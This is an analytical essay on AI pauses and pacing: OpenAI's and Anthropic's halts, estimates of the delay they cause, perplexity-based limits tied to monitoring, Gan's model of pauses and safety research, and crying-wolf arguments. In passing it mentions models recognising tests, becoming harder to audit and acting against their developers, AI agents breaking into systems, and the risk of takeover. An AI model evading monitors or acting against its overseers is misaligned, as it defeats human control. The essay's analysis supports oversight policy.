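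OpenAI's conduct can also be read more favorably. The company said it had contained the September incident, and the monitoring it added in August may have helped. It also paused a second time, more broadly, although the first pause had been costly. Barnett feared that temporary pauses would drag on because nobody would dare to end them. At OpenAI the pressure was to resume, and the danger was that a pause would end too early and have to be repeated.

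Both pauses mostly improved OpenAI's containment of its models. In November the company still wrote that it could not "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relied on isolation and monitoring. Better containment is a real benefit from a short pause when no solution to alignment is in sight, but the benefit may shrink because OpenAI has to contain each new model with defences that the previous models helped to test.

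### Anthropic's postponed run

In its second halt, Anthropic postponed pretraining, so the model did not exist yet. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage in which existing models act and can do damage.

Anthropic first disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. In the section on risks to investors, it said it had recently chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month". On 30 November, Amodei explained that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

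This makes the pause a conditional moratorium with a minimum length, and Anthropic alone judges when it has met the condition. The company continued its research and kept selling its models. It released new versions of two of them, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company.

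### How much delay the measures would cause

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far several of these measures would set back AI progress. Two of the milestones in its model are an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research and could fully automate it, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. The table combines figures from Lifland with one from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). The "intelligence explosion" in the table's last row is a period when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

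| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and about 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
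| Cap of 15% on the share of computing power used for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The first figure is surprising because it means that only about a twentieth of the six weeks turns into delay. Larsen and Dean's general explanation is that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power for training, computing power for experiments, or the labour of people and AI systems, or makes developers use these inputs less efficiently. Postponing one run delays a single use of one input by a few weeks. Meanwhile, researchers keep testing ideas, improving their training data and refining the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use what it has learned since November, so the new model should be somewhat better than one started in November. The company mainly loses the help that the new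 model would have given during those six weeks.

A waiting period does more because it slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. METR spent from mid-August to the end of October inside Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches reported that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. With a 14-day waiting period, researchers always work with a model at least two weeks behind the best one they have. That delays the first milestone by about the length of the wait and the second by nearly twice as much, probably because slower research also delays improvements to the models that do the research.

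The cap would be far more drastic. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Lowering the research share to 15% would remove more than three-quarters of the computing power used to make models more capable, and the cut would stay in place. Even so, they think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

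All these numbers come from a group that wants AI development to slow down, and from a model with a very wide range of outcomes. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. He also thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. Pachocki's view that pretraining is the main source of surprising new abilities would support a higher figure. But he expects the next big acceleration to come from AI systems doing research on pretraining methods, and postponing a run would not affect that research. The order of the measures is therefore more reliable than the exact delays.

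Delaying capabilities was not Anthropic's main aim, however. Finishing security measures before building a model is valuable because the model can't be stolen before it exists, even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date. Six weeks could be plenty for that work or far too little, depending on how much remained. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for a longer one. The estimates matter most to people who think alignment will take years, because a delay of two or three days would give them almost no useful time.

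### Why Amodei wants pacing but no pause

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety without relaxing its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI later did the same.

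In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. The law would impose the waiting period and let the government block training or release when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

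Amodei thinks the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can get its rivals to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals copy its safety methods, partly because they lose recruits to it if they don't. The theory works best for a leading company, though Amodei admits that such a company also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic would lose its influence over rivals if it alone halted for long, which helps explain why he would rather slow down than stop.

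Mowshowitz objects that such a company starts a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety, and he considers even the leader's standard of safety woefully inadequate. Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years, and he objects that the American lead over China is far too short for domestic pacing to be enough.

Amodei's most important reason for opposing a pause is his belief that developers can build AI safely, because it would count even against a worldwide pause that included China. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That is a new pledge to pause, nine months after the company dropped its old one, but it applies only if the company's leaders change their minds. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei holds the belief, or why he expects to notice in time if it is wrong. OpenAI's experience in August gives some reason to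 doubt that he would, since its staff were looking hard for weaknesses in their own systems and still missed many.

### Limits tied to what people can monitor

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different way to decide when to stop. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki called for a common limit that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit.

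He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, with the sign reversed. A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on text that the model did not see in training, currently the company's own code.

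GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on this test, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for those models. Small improvements in prediction have therefore accompanied very large gains in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and to recognise more often that they are being tested. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

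His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This is a more modest condition for ending a pause than proof of safety, and researchers could probably tell whether they had met it. A model that people can monitor may still behave badly, but they would have a better chance of noticing.

The problem with the limit is its measure, perplexity. Pachocki concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare because the companies use different data, and that nobody knows how low the score can go. He also concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. A developer could therefore stop pretraining at the limit and keep making the model more powerful by other means. That would be a serious gap in any binding rule, and it is presumably why he wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

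Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores. He quoted Tenobrus of METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to counting computing power. Tenobrus's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

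Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on his proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, with the criteria for the first focused on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

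Altman and Brockman also proposed limiting how much smarter than people an AI may become. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. If so, solving alignment would not be enough to justify going further. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman thought the limit could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew, and that he admitted "the details will matter a lot". He and Brockman gave no number or timetable, and named no body to enforce the limits. Until the companies agree on a first threshold, the proposal cannot stop any particular training run.

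### What outsiders can see, and what a pause costs

Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" in a race with such short leads. Both companies want common rules so that a careful developer does not fall behind.

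Tech Trenches doubted that Anthropic had given up much, and asked how anyone outside the company would know that a pause had happened. Nobody else had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin in January. The newsletter did believe that Anthropic had delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors had read about the delay in October as a business risk, while the public heard about it as an act of responsibility after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches compared this with a series of earlier warnings, starting with GPT-2 in 2019.

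The newsletter pointed out that the products that bring in money had still arrived on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the delay. Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June, is a better comparison. Amodei had written in October that holding it back probably used up much of a lead of several months. Keeping a finished model from most customers for four months clearly sets a company back more than starting the next one six weeks late.

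The AI Futures Project's estimate also supports the charge. If the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only a few days, it probably does little to reduce Anthropic's research lead either. The company may still lose sales from releasing its next product later, but Amodei wrongly treats a six-week delay as nearly six weeks of lost progress.

The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. The company spent heavily on monitoring, stopped valuable runs, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet its researchers set a record for experiments in the month it announced the first pause. Both can be true if the pause delayed the biggest models but not the search for better methods.

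Anthropic's lobbying has also made people suspicious. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under it, a judge could stop a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only to avert an imminent disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches considered the draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants. But the company may have changed its position after criticism, since one of its policy staff had promised to revise the part about state rules within days.

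Embedded evaluators were supposed to make such promises easier to check, but they have seen less than the companies first offered. Mowshowitz found that neither company had given them as much access as an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR published its findings on the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The 14-day rule is also hard to check. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but he did not say that anyone would verify the 14 days or publish a record of how Anthropic used the model.

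As a remedy, Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Rivals and the public could then see whether a company that claimed to be pausing had moved its computing power to other work. Such an audit would also have shown that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October, if the totals had been published often enough.

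Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they cannot draw a crisp line. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety work, and for now Anthropic decides what qualifies.

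## A worked model of what a pause buys

Larsen and Dean estimated how long various measures would delay AI, but a delay reduces risk only if people use it to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how much safety a delay could provide. Gan, who is at Texas A&M University, also wrote *Agreements Have a Clock*. He asks when a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to avoid delaying AI so long that a rival takes the lead. By catastrophe he means people irreversibly losing control of AI.

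Gan models the period from when AI has fully automated software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, two milestones he takes from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and it uses half for making models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

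### Danger from each advance and from each month

Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capabilities advance, not how quickly. State hazard is the danger from each month that a model of a given capability exists, because the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

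Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months. The total step hazard stays the same, while the state hazard grows. So in this model a slowdown that teaches nobody anything makes catastrophe more likely. Delay is worthwhile mainly because of the safety knowledge that researchers build up in the meantime. Gan treats this knowledge as a stock, S, which protects against every later model as well as the present one:

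monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of development) × e^(−S)

Each addition of about 0.69 to S, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard.

Gan adds up the monthly hazards into a total, H, and calculates the probability of catastrophe over the whole period as P = 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% requires e^(−H) to equal 0.25, so H is about 1.39. Halving that total would reduce the probability only to 50%, so when the danger is this high, researchers have to reduce the hazard several-fold.

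The danger is also concentrated at the end of the 18 months, when AI advances fastest and the models are most dangerous. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

### How productive safety research has to be

In Gan's scenario, the government limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet it.

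Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At that rate, later hazard halves in about eight months. Putting all the computing power into safety research would multiply its share by 20 but make learning only 2.7 times as fast, because he assumes diminishing returns and because half of ordinary learning, such as studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power. Hazard would then halve every 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings would take about 17 months.

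Development can take at most 30 months, the 18 it takes at full speed plus the 12 months of delay that the leading country can tolerate. Researchers could therefore be somewhat less productive than Gan assumes and still finish in time. The minimum is 17.2/30, or about 0.57 times the assumed productivity. If safety research is less productive than that, no policy can keep both promises, whether it involves pausing, slowing down or reordering the research.

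Even this minimum is generous, because a company that used all its computing power for safety for 30 months would have none left to develop the final model.

### Learn first, then develop

Gan's own policy is "learn then replay". The company pauses development for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Then it develops AI along the same path it would have taken at full speed, but a year later. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth. The company can use the other seven-eighths for more safety research.

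This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed under the original assumptions. If research is as productive as assumed, the risk falls to 2%. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of AI services over five years, which is that low only because services grow so quickly that most of their value comes after the policy ends. A government with good evidence that safety research is at least as productive as assumed could instead choose 7.5 months of learning and then 39% of computing power for customers. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and a risk of about 8% would remain.

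The policy is hard to imagine in practice. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any rule, but companies without a paying customer for two and a half years could hardly afford to buy more chips. Unless a government paid for them, computing power would grow more slowly and the later development would take up a larger share of it.

### Where the freed computing power goes

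In the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, all computing power would go to customers. Gan compares this with a pause in which customers keep their usual share and the computing power freed from capabilities research goes to safety. He also considers a slowdown in which 7.7% of computing power goes to capabilities research and 25% to safety. Each option delays development by up to about a year. The table gives the resulting probability of catastrophe, with the hazards adjusted so that development at full speed carries a 75% risk in every column.

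| Policy | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Pause, freed computing power to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Slower development with more safety research | 16% | 60% | 80% |

Gan's model gives the most direct answer available to whether a pause helps when nobody has a solution. A pause can help even if researchers don't solve alignment before it ends, as long as they make progress that still protects people against later models. If they make as much progress as Gan assumes, a year of safety research removes most of the danger, while a year of serving customers removes little. If they make no progress, it hardly matters which pause a government chooses, and slowing development without pausing makes things worse.

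The AI Futures Project would like a pause to include safety research but leaves it out of the simplest version, because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. The project suggests requiring companies to publish everything they do with their safety research allowance. A company that used the allowance for capabilities research would then pay for all the computing power and share the results with its competitors. But the requirement might also lead companies to avoid using their best methods in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

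A limit on monthly risk can also backfire. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the limit in Gan's scenario delays development by more than four years and raises the probability of catastrophe to 95%. During those years, the company has fairly dangerous models and stays just within the limit each month. A constant hazard at the limit would add up to a 77% risk even over 30 months. Any similar rule, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 1% per company per month, has this problem unless the government also limits the total risk.

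### Where the numbers come from

The model's main inputs (the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year's delay) are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project gave the first two "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment would be.

The assumed productivity comes from the same example, in which regulation reduces the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and finds the productivity that produces the 40%. A year of research has to cut later hazard to about 36% of its original level, which reduces H from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds about 0.02, bringing H to 0.51, which gives a probability of 40%.

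But the AI Futures Project expected its regulation both to provide time and to lead companies to choose safer designs, spend more on monitoring and withdraw models that misbehaved. If those measures account for part of the improvement, safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. Because the figure of 0.57 is a fraction of a guessed number, a government cannot use it to judge whether real safety research is productive enough.

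Some of the results change little under different guesses. The minimum falls only to 0.50 if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. It stays at 0.57 whether the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan makes the monthly limit stricter in proportion. He does not test a lower risk with the same limit.

Nobody has measured safety productivity in the units the model uses, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so soon. Researchers can count how many bad behaviours a new method removes in tests, but not how many catastrophes it prevents, because none have occurred. Better evidence would be valuable even if it didn't improve the methods, because a government that could rule out very low productivity would need a less burdensome policy.

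Safety knowledge may also not accumulate in the way Gan describes. GPT-4, for example, soon made some safety papers on ChatGPT obsolete. If half of safety knowledge loses its value over the period, learn then replay needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, even with all spare computing power going to safety. And if alignment depends on a single breakthrough, researchers might hardly reduce the hazard for years and then reduce it a great deal at once. A pause would then be a bet on when the breakthrough comes, and an average rate of progress would be little help in estimating the odds.

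### Pausing early or late

Gan calculates the value of a month's pause by multiplying the knowledge gained by the hazard still ahead, then subtracting the danger of keeping the present model for another month. At the start of the 18 months, with safety research at its usual share, this is about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The value falls as development proceeds and is negative after about month 16, because less hazard remains to be reduced and the present model becomes more dangerous.

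An early pause does best under Gan's main assumptions. A year-long pause at the very start reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, provided that the freed computing power goes to safety and that development then follows its original path.

The usual argument for delaying a pause is that researchers learn more about safety from better models. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once the first system with general human-level abilities exists. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing at its design, and could use it to help with safety research. He imagines safety progress being very rapid for weeks or months, staying fast for about another year, and then slowing gradually. Under many combinations of assumptions, he finds it best to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

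Gan tests a version of this argument. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period but all knowledge keeps its value, starting immediately is still best. If half the knowledge loses its value but productivity stays constant, the best time to start is only slightly later, in month 2. If both change, the best time is about month 9, and waiting until then leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

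Three percentage points is a small gain from waiting, and a government would not know in advance whether the assumptions behind that gain were true. Gan's formulas imply that in his main scenario the same wait would raise the risk from 15% to about 24%. In this example, a government loses more by waiting when it should have paused than by pausing too early.

A late pause also cannot undo danger that has already passed. Gan finds that, with a monthly limit about three times as loose as the main one and both assumptions that favour waiting, a year-long pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it started earlier, the knowledge would fade before the most dangerous models arrived, and if it started later, the company would already have broken the limit. Hitting a window of just over two months would require measurements of danger that nobody can make, which is also a problem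 for Alexander's surgical pause.

However, "early" in this comparison means soon after AI has automated software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone, so Gan's result does not show that a pause in 2023 or 2026 would have been better than one at the milestone. In August 2026 they were confident about slowing AI aggressively from roughly that milestone, but disagreed about starting immediately, which some thought was clearly good in expectation and others thought was neutral or weakly good.

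They also gave practical reasons not to wait. A government that plans to act at the milestone may change its mind, or people may not agree that the milestone has been reached until AI has passed more dangerous ones. Acting earlier would set a precedent and give officials practice. These arguments probably deserve more weight than the model's small differences between start dates, because they do not require knowing how productive safety research will be. They do not settle whether an early call would damage its supporters' credibility.

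### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom reaches his conclusion partly by considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those numbers, launching immediately would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%.

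That calculation leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer. When Bostrom includes it, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress also favours an early launch, because people keep dying of other causes while the risk barely falls. But if the initial risk is extreme and research makes almost no progress, he finds it is best never to launch.

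So the lack of an alignment solution does not by itself count for or against a long halt. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate and research is not making progress has little reason to wait, at least in Bostrom's terms, while someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has reason to wait forever.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He was worried to find that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. This helps explain why Bostrom's figures are so high. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss Bostrom leaves for another analysis.

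Many readers disliked the omission. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the calculation had almost no relevance to policy but expected people to cite it in favour of acceleration anyway. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom conceded that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but defended it as one part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

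Bostrom's late pause also depends on keeping a very capable system under control while researchers study it. His basic model assumes that disaster happens at launch or not at all, while Gan's assumes that an AI system is dangerous as soon as it exists. The Hugging Face attack suggests that Gan's assumption is closer to the truth, so the time when researchers can learn most from a system might also be when keeping it is most dangerous.

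### What happens when development resumes

Gan's model also estimates the effect of the overhang. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start and then goes back to using half its computing power for capabilities research, it reaches the final milestone only about five months late, because it has accumulated more computing power and catches up quickly.

In the worked model, catching up lowers the risk. Even if safety research produces nothing, a one-year pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the company then spends less time with each of the more dangerous AI models. If the pause begins after about month 13, the danger of keeping the existing AI model outweighs this benefit, and a pause from month 15 raises the risk to about 83%.

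This result depends on an advance being equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Gan acknowledges that if faster development makes each advance more dangerous, catching up could increase the risk. It seems more likely that speed does add danger, since developers who move quickly have less time to examine each model before building the next. OpenAI needed two pauses to find weaknesses in its own test environments even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

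Learn then replay avoids the jump by limiting how much computing power the company may spend on capabilities after the pause, so it needs rules that stay in force once the pause ends. A six-month halt followed by unrestricted training would not prevent the jump. The AI Futures Project thinks the problem could be worse after a long international agreement, because unused computing power would keep accumulating and could cause very rapid development if the agreement collapsed.

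Companies that obeyed the pause could also resume development with less of a lead, and so have less time for caution when their models became more dangerous. Gan allows only about a year of delay in total. If the United States used up that year before AI had automated software engineering, it might have none left for the period that his model covers. A country could avoid this only by rebuilding its lead or by persuading its rivals to stop too.

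### How much of a lead the United States has

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China. But it thought China would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing, because Chinese developers learn so much from American work. The one-year delay in Gan's scenario comes from this estimate.

An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk reaches similar figures. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, counted from public release. American companies often keep their best models private for a while, so the writer suspects the true lead is about two months longer. The article also cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that the leading American companies' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by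 itself produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would soon have no newer models to copy. The writer therefore expects restrictions on American computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. New defences against distillation make this harder to predict. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have left copiers with 90–99% less data. If that reduction lasts, the American lead should grow, but a pause would also do less to slow China, which would already be relying more on its own research.

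Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in research matters less than computing power. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with only part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. He also points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so steadier development might be no slower overall.

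His argument supports pacing more strongly than it supports a complete halt. A company that has stopped capabilities research can use its extra chips to run more copies of its existing models, but not to keep up with a rival's research. The advantage could also shrink if export controls on chips failed. Parrack adds that the lead is worth little while China could steal American models or methods overnight. Pausing to improve security might therefore preserve more of the lead than it loses.

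In Gan's scenario, a shorter lead makes the two promises much harder to keep. If the United States could delay for only six months, the minimum safety productivity at the same monthly limit would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72 of the assumed level. Learn then replay would need about 0.91. If China joined the pause and the two countries could delay for five years, the minimum would fall to about 0.22. More time can make up for weak safety research, as long as the research produces something and existing models stay under control during the delay.

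## The crying-wolf argument, and what tornado warnings show about false alarms

Gan's model favours an early pause, but it leaves out the reputation of the people who call for one. According to the crying-wolf argument, if they call for a halt and no disaster follows, they lose some of that reputation, so a later and better-timed call may fail.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made this argument in June 2023, three months after the letter asking for a six-month pause. He or she feared that efforts to alert the public had been "too successful too soon". The contributor thought AI that could cause extinction was probably more than ten years away, so by 2028 people might have seen many benefits, some moderate harms and no catastrophe. The warnings of 2023 would then look silly just as the danger was nearing its peak. The contributor compared this to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972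 report which warned that economic growth would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, and which many people later dismissed as a failed prophecy.

The contributor did not think people should have kept quiet, since the world might need to start early even if it had decades. The contributor advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knows when the danger will come and that it may be much more than ten years away. They were also advised to avoid quarrelling with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in five years, and to think about how to protect politicians who had risked their reputations by speaking up.

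One reader replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 even if the most powerful systems were decades away, so few people would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. The contributor accepted that this was plausible or even likely. Another reader disagreed, arguing that if AI kept getting more useful and nobody suffered the predicted harms, people would become more confident that it was safe. The quiet years that the post imagined have not arrived, since AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems by 2026. But the crying-wolf argument could still apply to any call for a halt that comes well before a catastrophe.

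Some people apply the crying-wolf argument to pauses as well as to warnings. They think the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing in total, and that campaigners should save those months for when they matter. A pause that came too early might let China catch up, or do so little about any immediate risk that the industry could easily discredit it. One participant in a 2026 discussion of the question thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one less likely.

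### How much trust should a false alarm cost?

The answer depends on what the warner said. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 50% chance that a warner is reliable, meaning that the warner's probabilities are correct, and expects no disaster if the warner is unreliable. The warner says a disaster is 90% likely, and nothing happens.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the new level of trust. Beforehand, the audience saw a 5% chance (50% × 10%) that the warner was reliable but no disaster would happen, and a 50% chance (50% × 100%) that the warner was unreliable and no disaster would happen. Once the danger has passed without a disaster, the chance that the warner is reliable falls to 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%.

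If the warner had said a disaster was only 10% likely, the same calculation would give 45/(45 + 50), or about 47%. The audience has hardly any reason to lose trust, because a reliable warner would also have expected nothing to happen. It would take about 22 separate 10% warnings, all followed by no disaster, to damage trust as much as one 90% warning followed by no disaster.

The time span matters too. The next table repeats the calculation for warnings about the coming ten years, with the risk spread evenly across those years.

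| Stated chance of disaster within ten years | Trust after 1 quiet year | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.7% | 49% | 47% |
| 50% | 48% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% | 24% | 9% |

When someone warns of a disaster without saying how soon to expect it, the audience has to guess. Someone who means that a disaster is 90% likely within thirty years should still have 41% of the audience's trust after five years without one. But if the audience thought the warning meant within five years, trust will fall to 9%. The 2023 letter gave neither a probability nor a date, so each reader could decide when its signatories had been proved wrong.

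The calculation changes if developers halt. Even a reliable warner would then expect no disaster, so the absence of one is not evidence against the warner, and trust should stay at 50%. An audience that overlooks this will mistake a successful halt for a false alarm. But the people who asked for the halt cannot show that it prevented a disaster, and a warner who was wrong can also claim that it did.

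Trust can also recover. If the failed 90% warning were followed by an incident that was ten times as likely with a reliable warner as with an unreliable one, trust would rise from 9% back to 50%. The attack on Hugging Face may have had this effect on some people who had dismissed earlier warnings. It would have had much less effect on someone who expected AI agents to cause security incidents but not to threaten humanity.

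Real audiences do not calculate like this. Many people may remember only that somebody raised an alarm and nothing happened, whatever probability the warner gave. The example shows how much trust people should lose in a warner after a false alarm, but experiments are needed to find out how much they actually lose.

### Reasons to warn early anyway

Katja Grace objects to how people now use the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The boy lied, but people accuse others of crying wolf for honestly raising an alarm about something that turned out well. She argues that if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much damage as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. She worries that people who see real risks from AI stay silent because they believe they will get only one chance to be heard.

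But Grace's calculation counts only the direct harm of a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm also makes people two percentage points less likely to respond to a real attack. If an attack does 100 units of harm and a needless alarm does 1, this effect raises the harm of each false alarm from 1 to 3, so preventing an attack is worth about 33 false alarms. The crying-wolf effect is therefore a reason to be more selective, but it would have to be enormous to justify waiting for certainty before warning of a catastrophe. Grace does not want to excuse every alarmist, and she proposes recording and scoring what people and movements predict, so that a warner could be wrong about one unlikely event without losing all credibility.

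Another reason to start early is that political support takes years to build. A participant in the 2026 discussion said a pause would need support among politicians and the public, a workable plan, negotiations between countries, and probably a second round after the first one failed. Even then, governments might agree to begin the pause two years later. Someone who waits until the danger is obvious will therefore get a pause long after it was needed.

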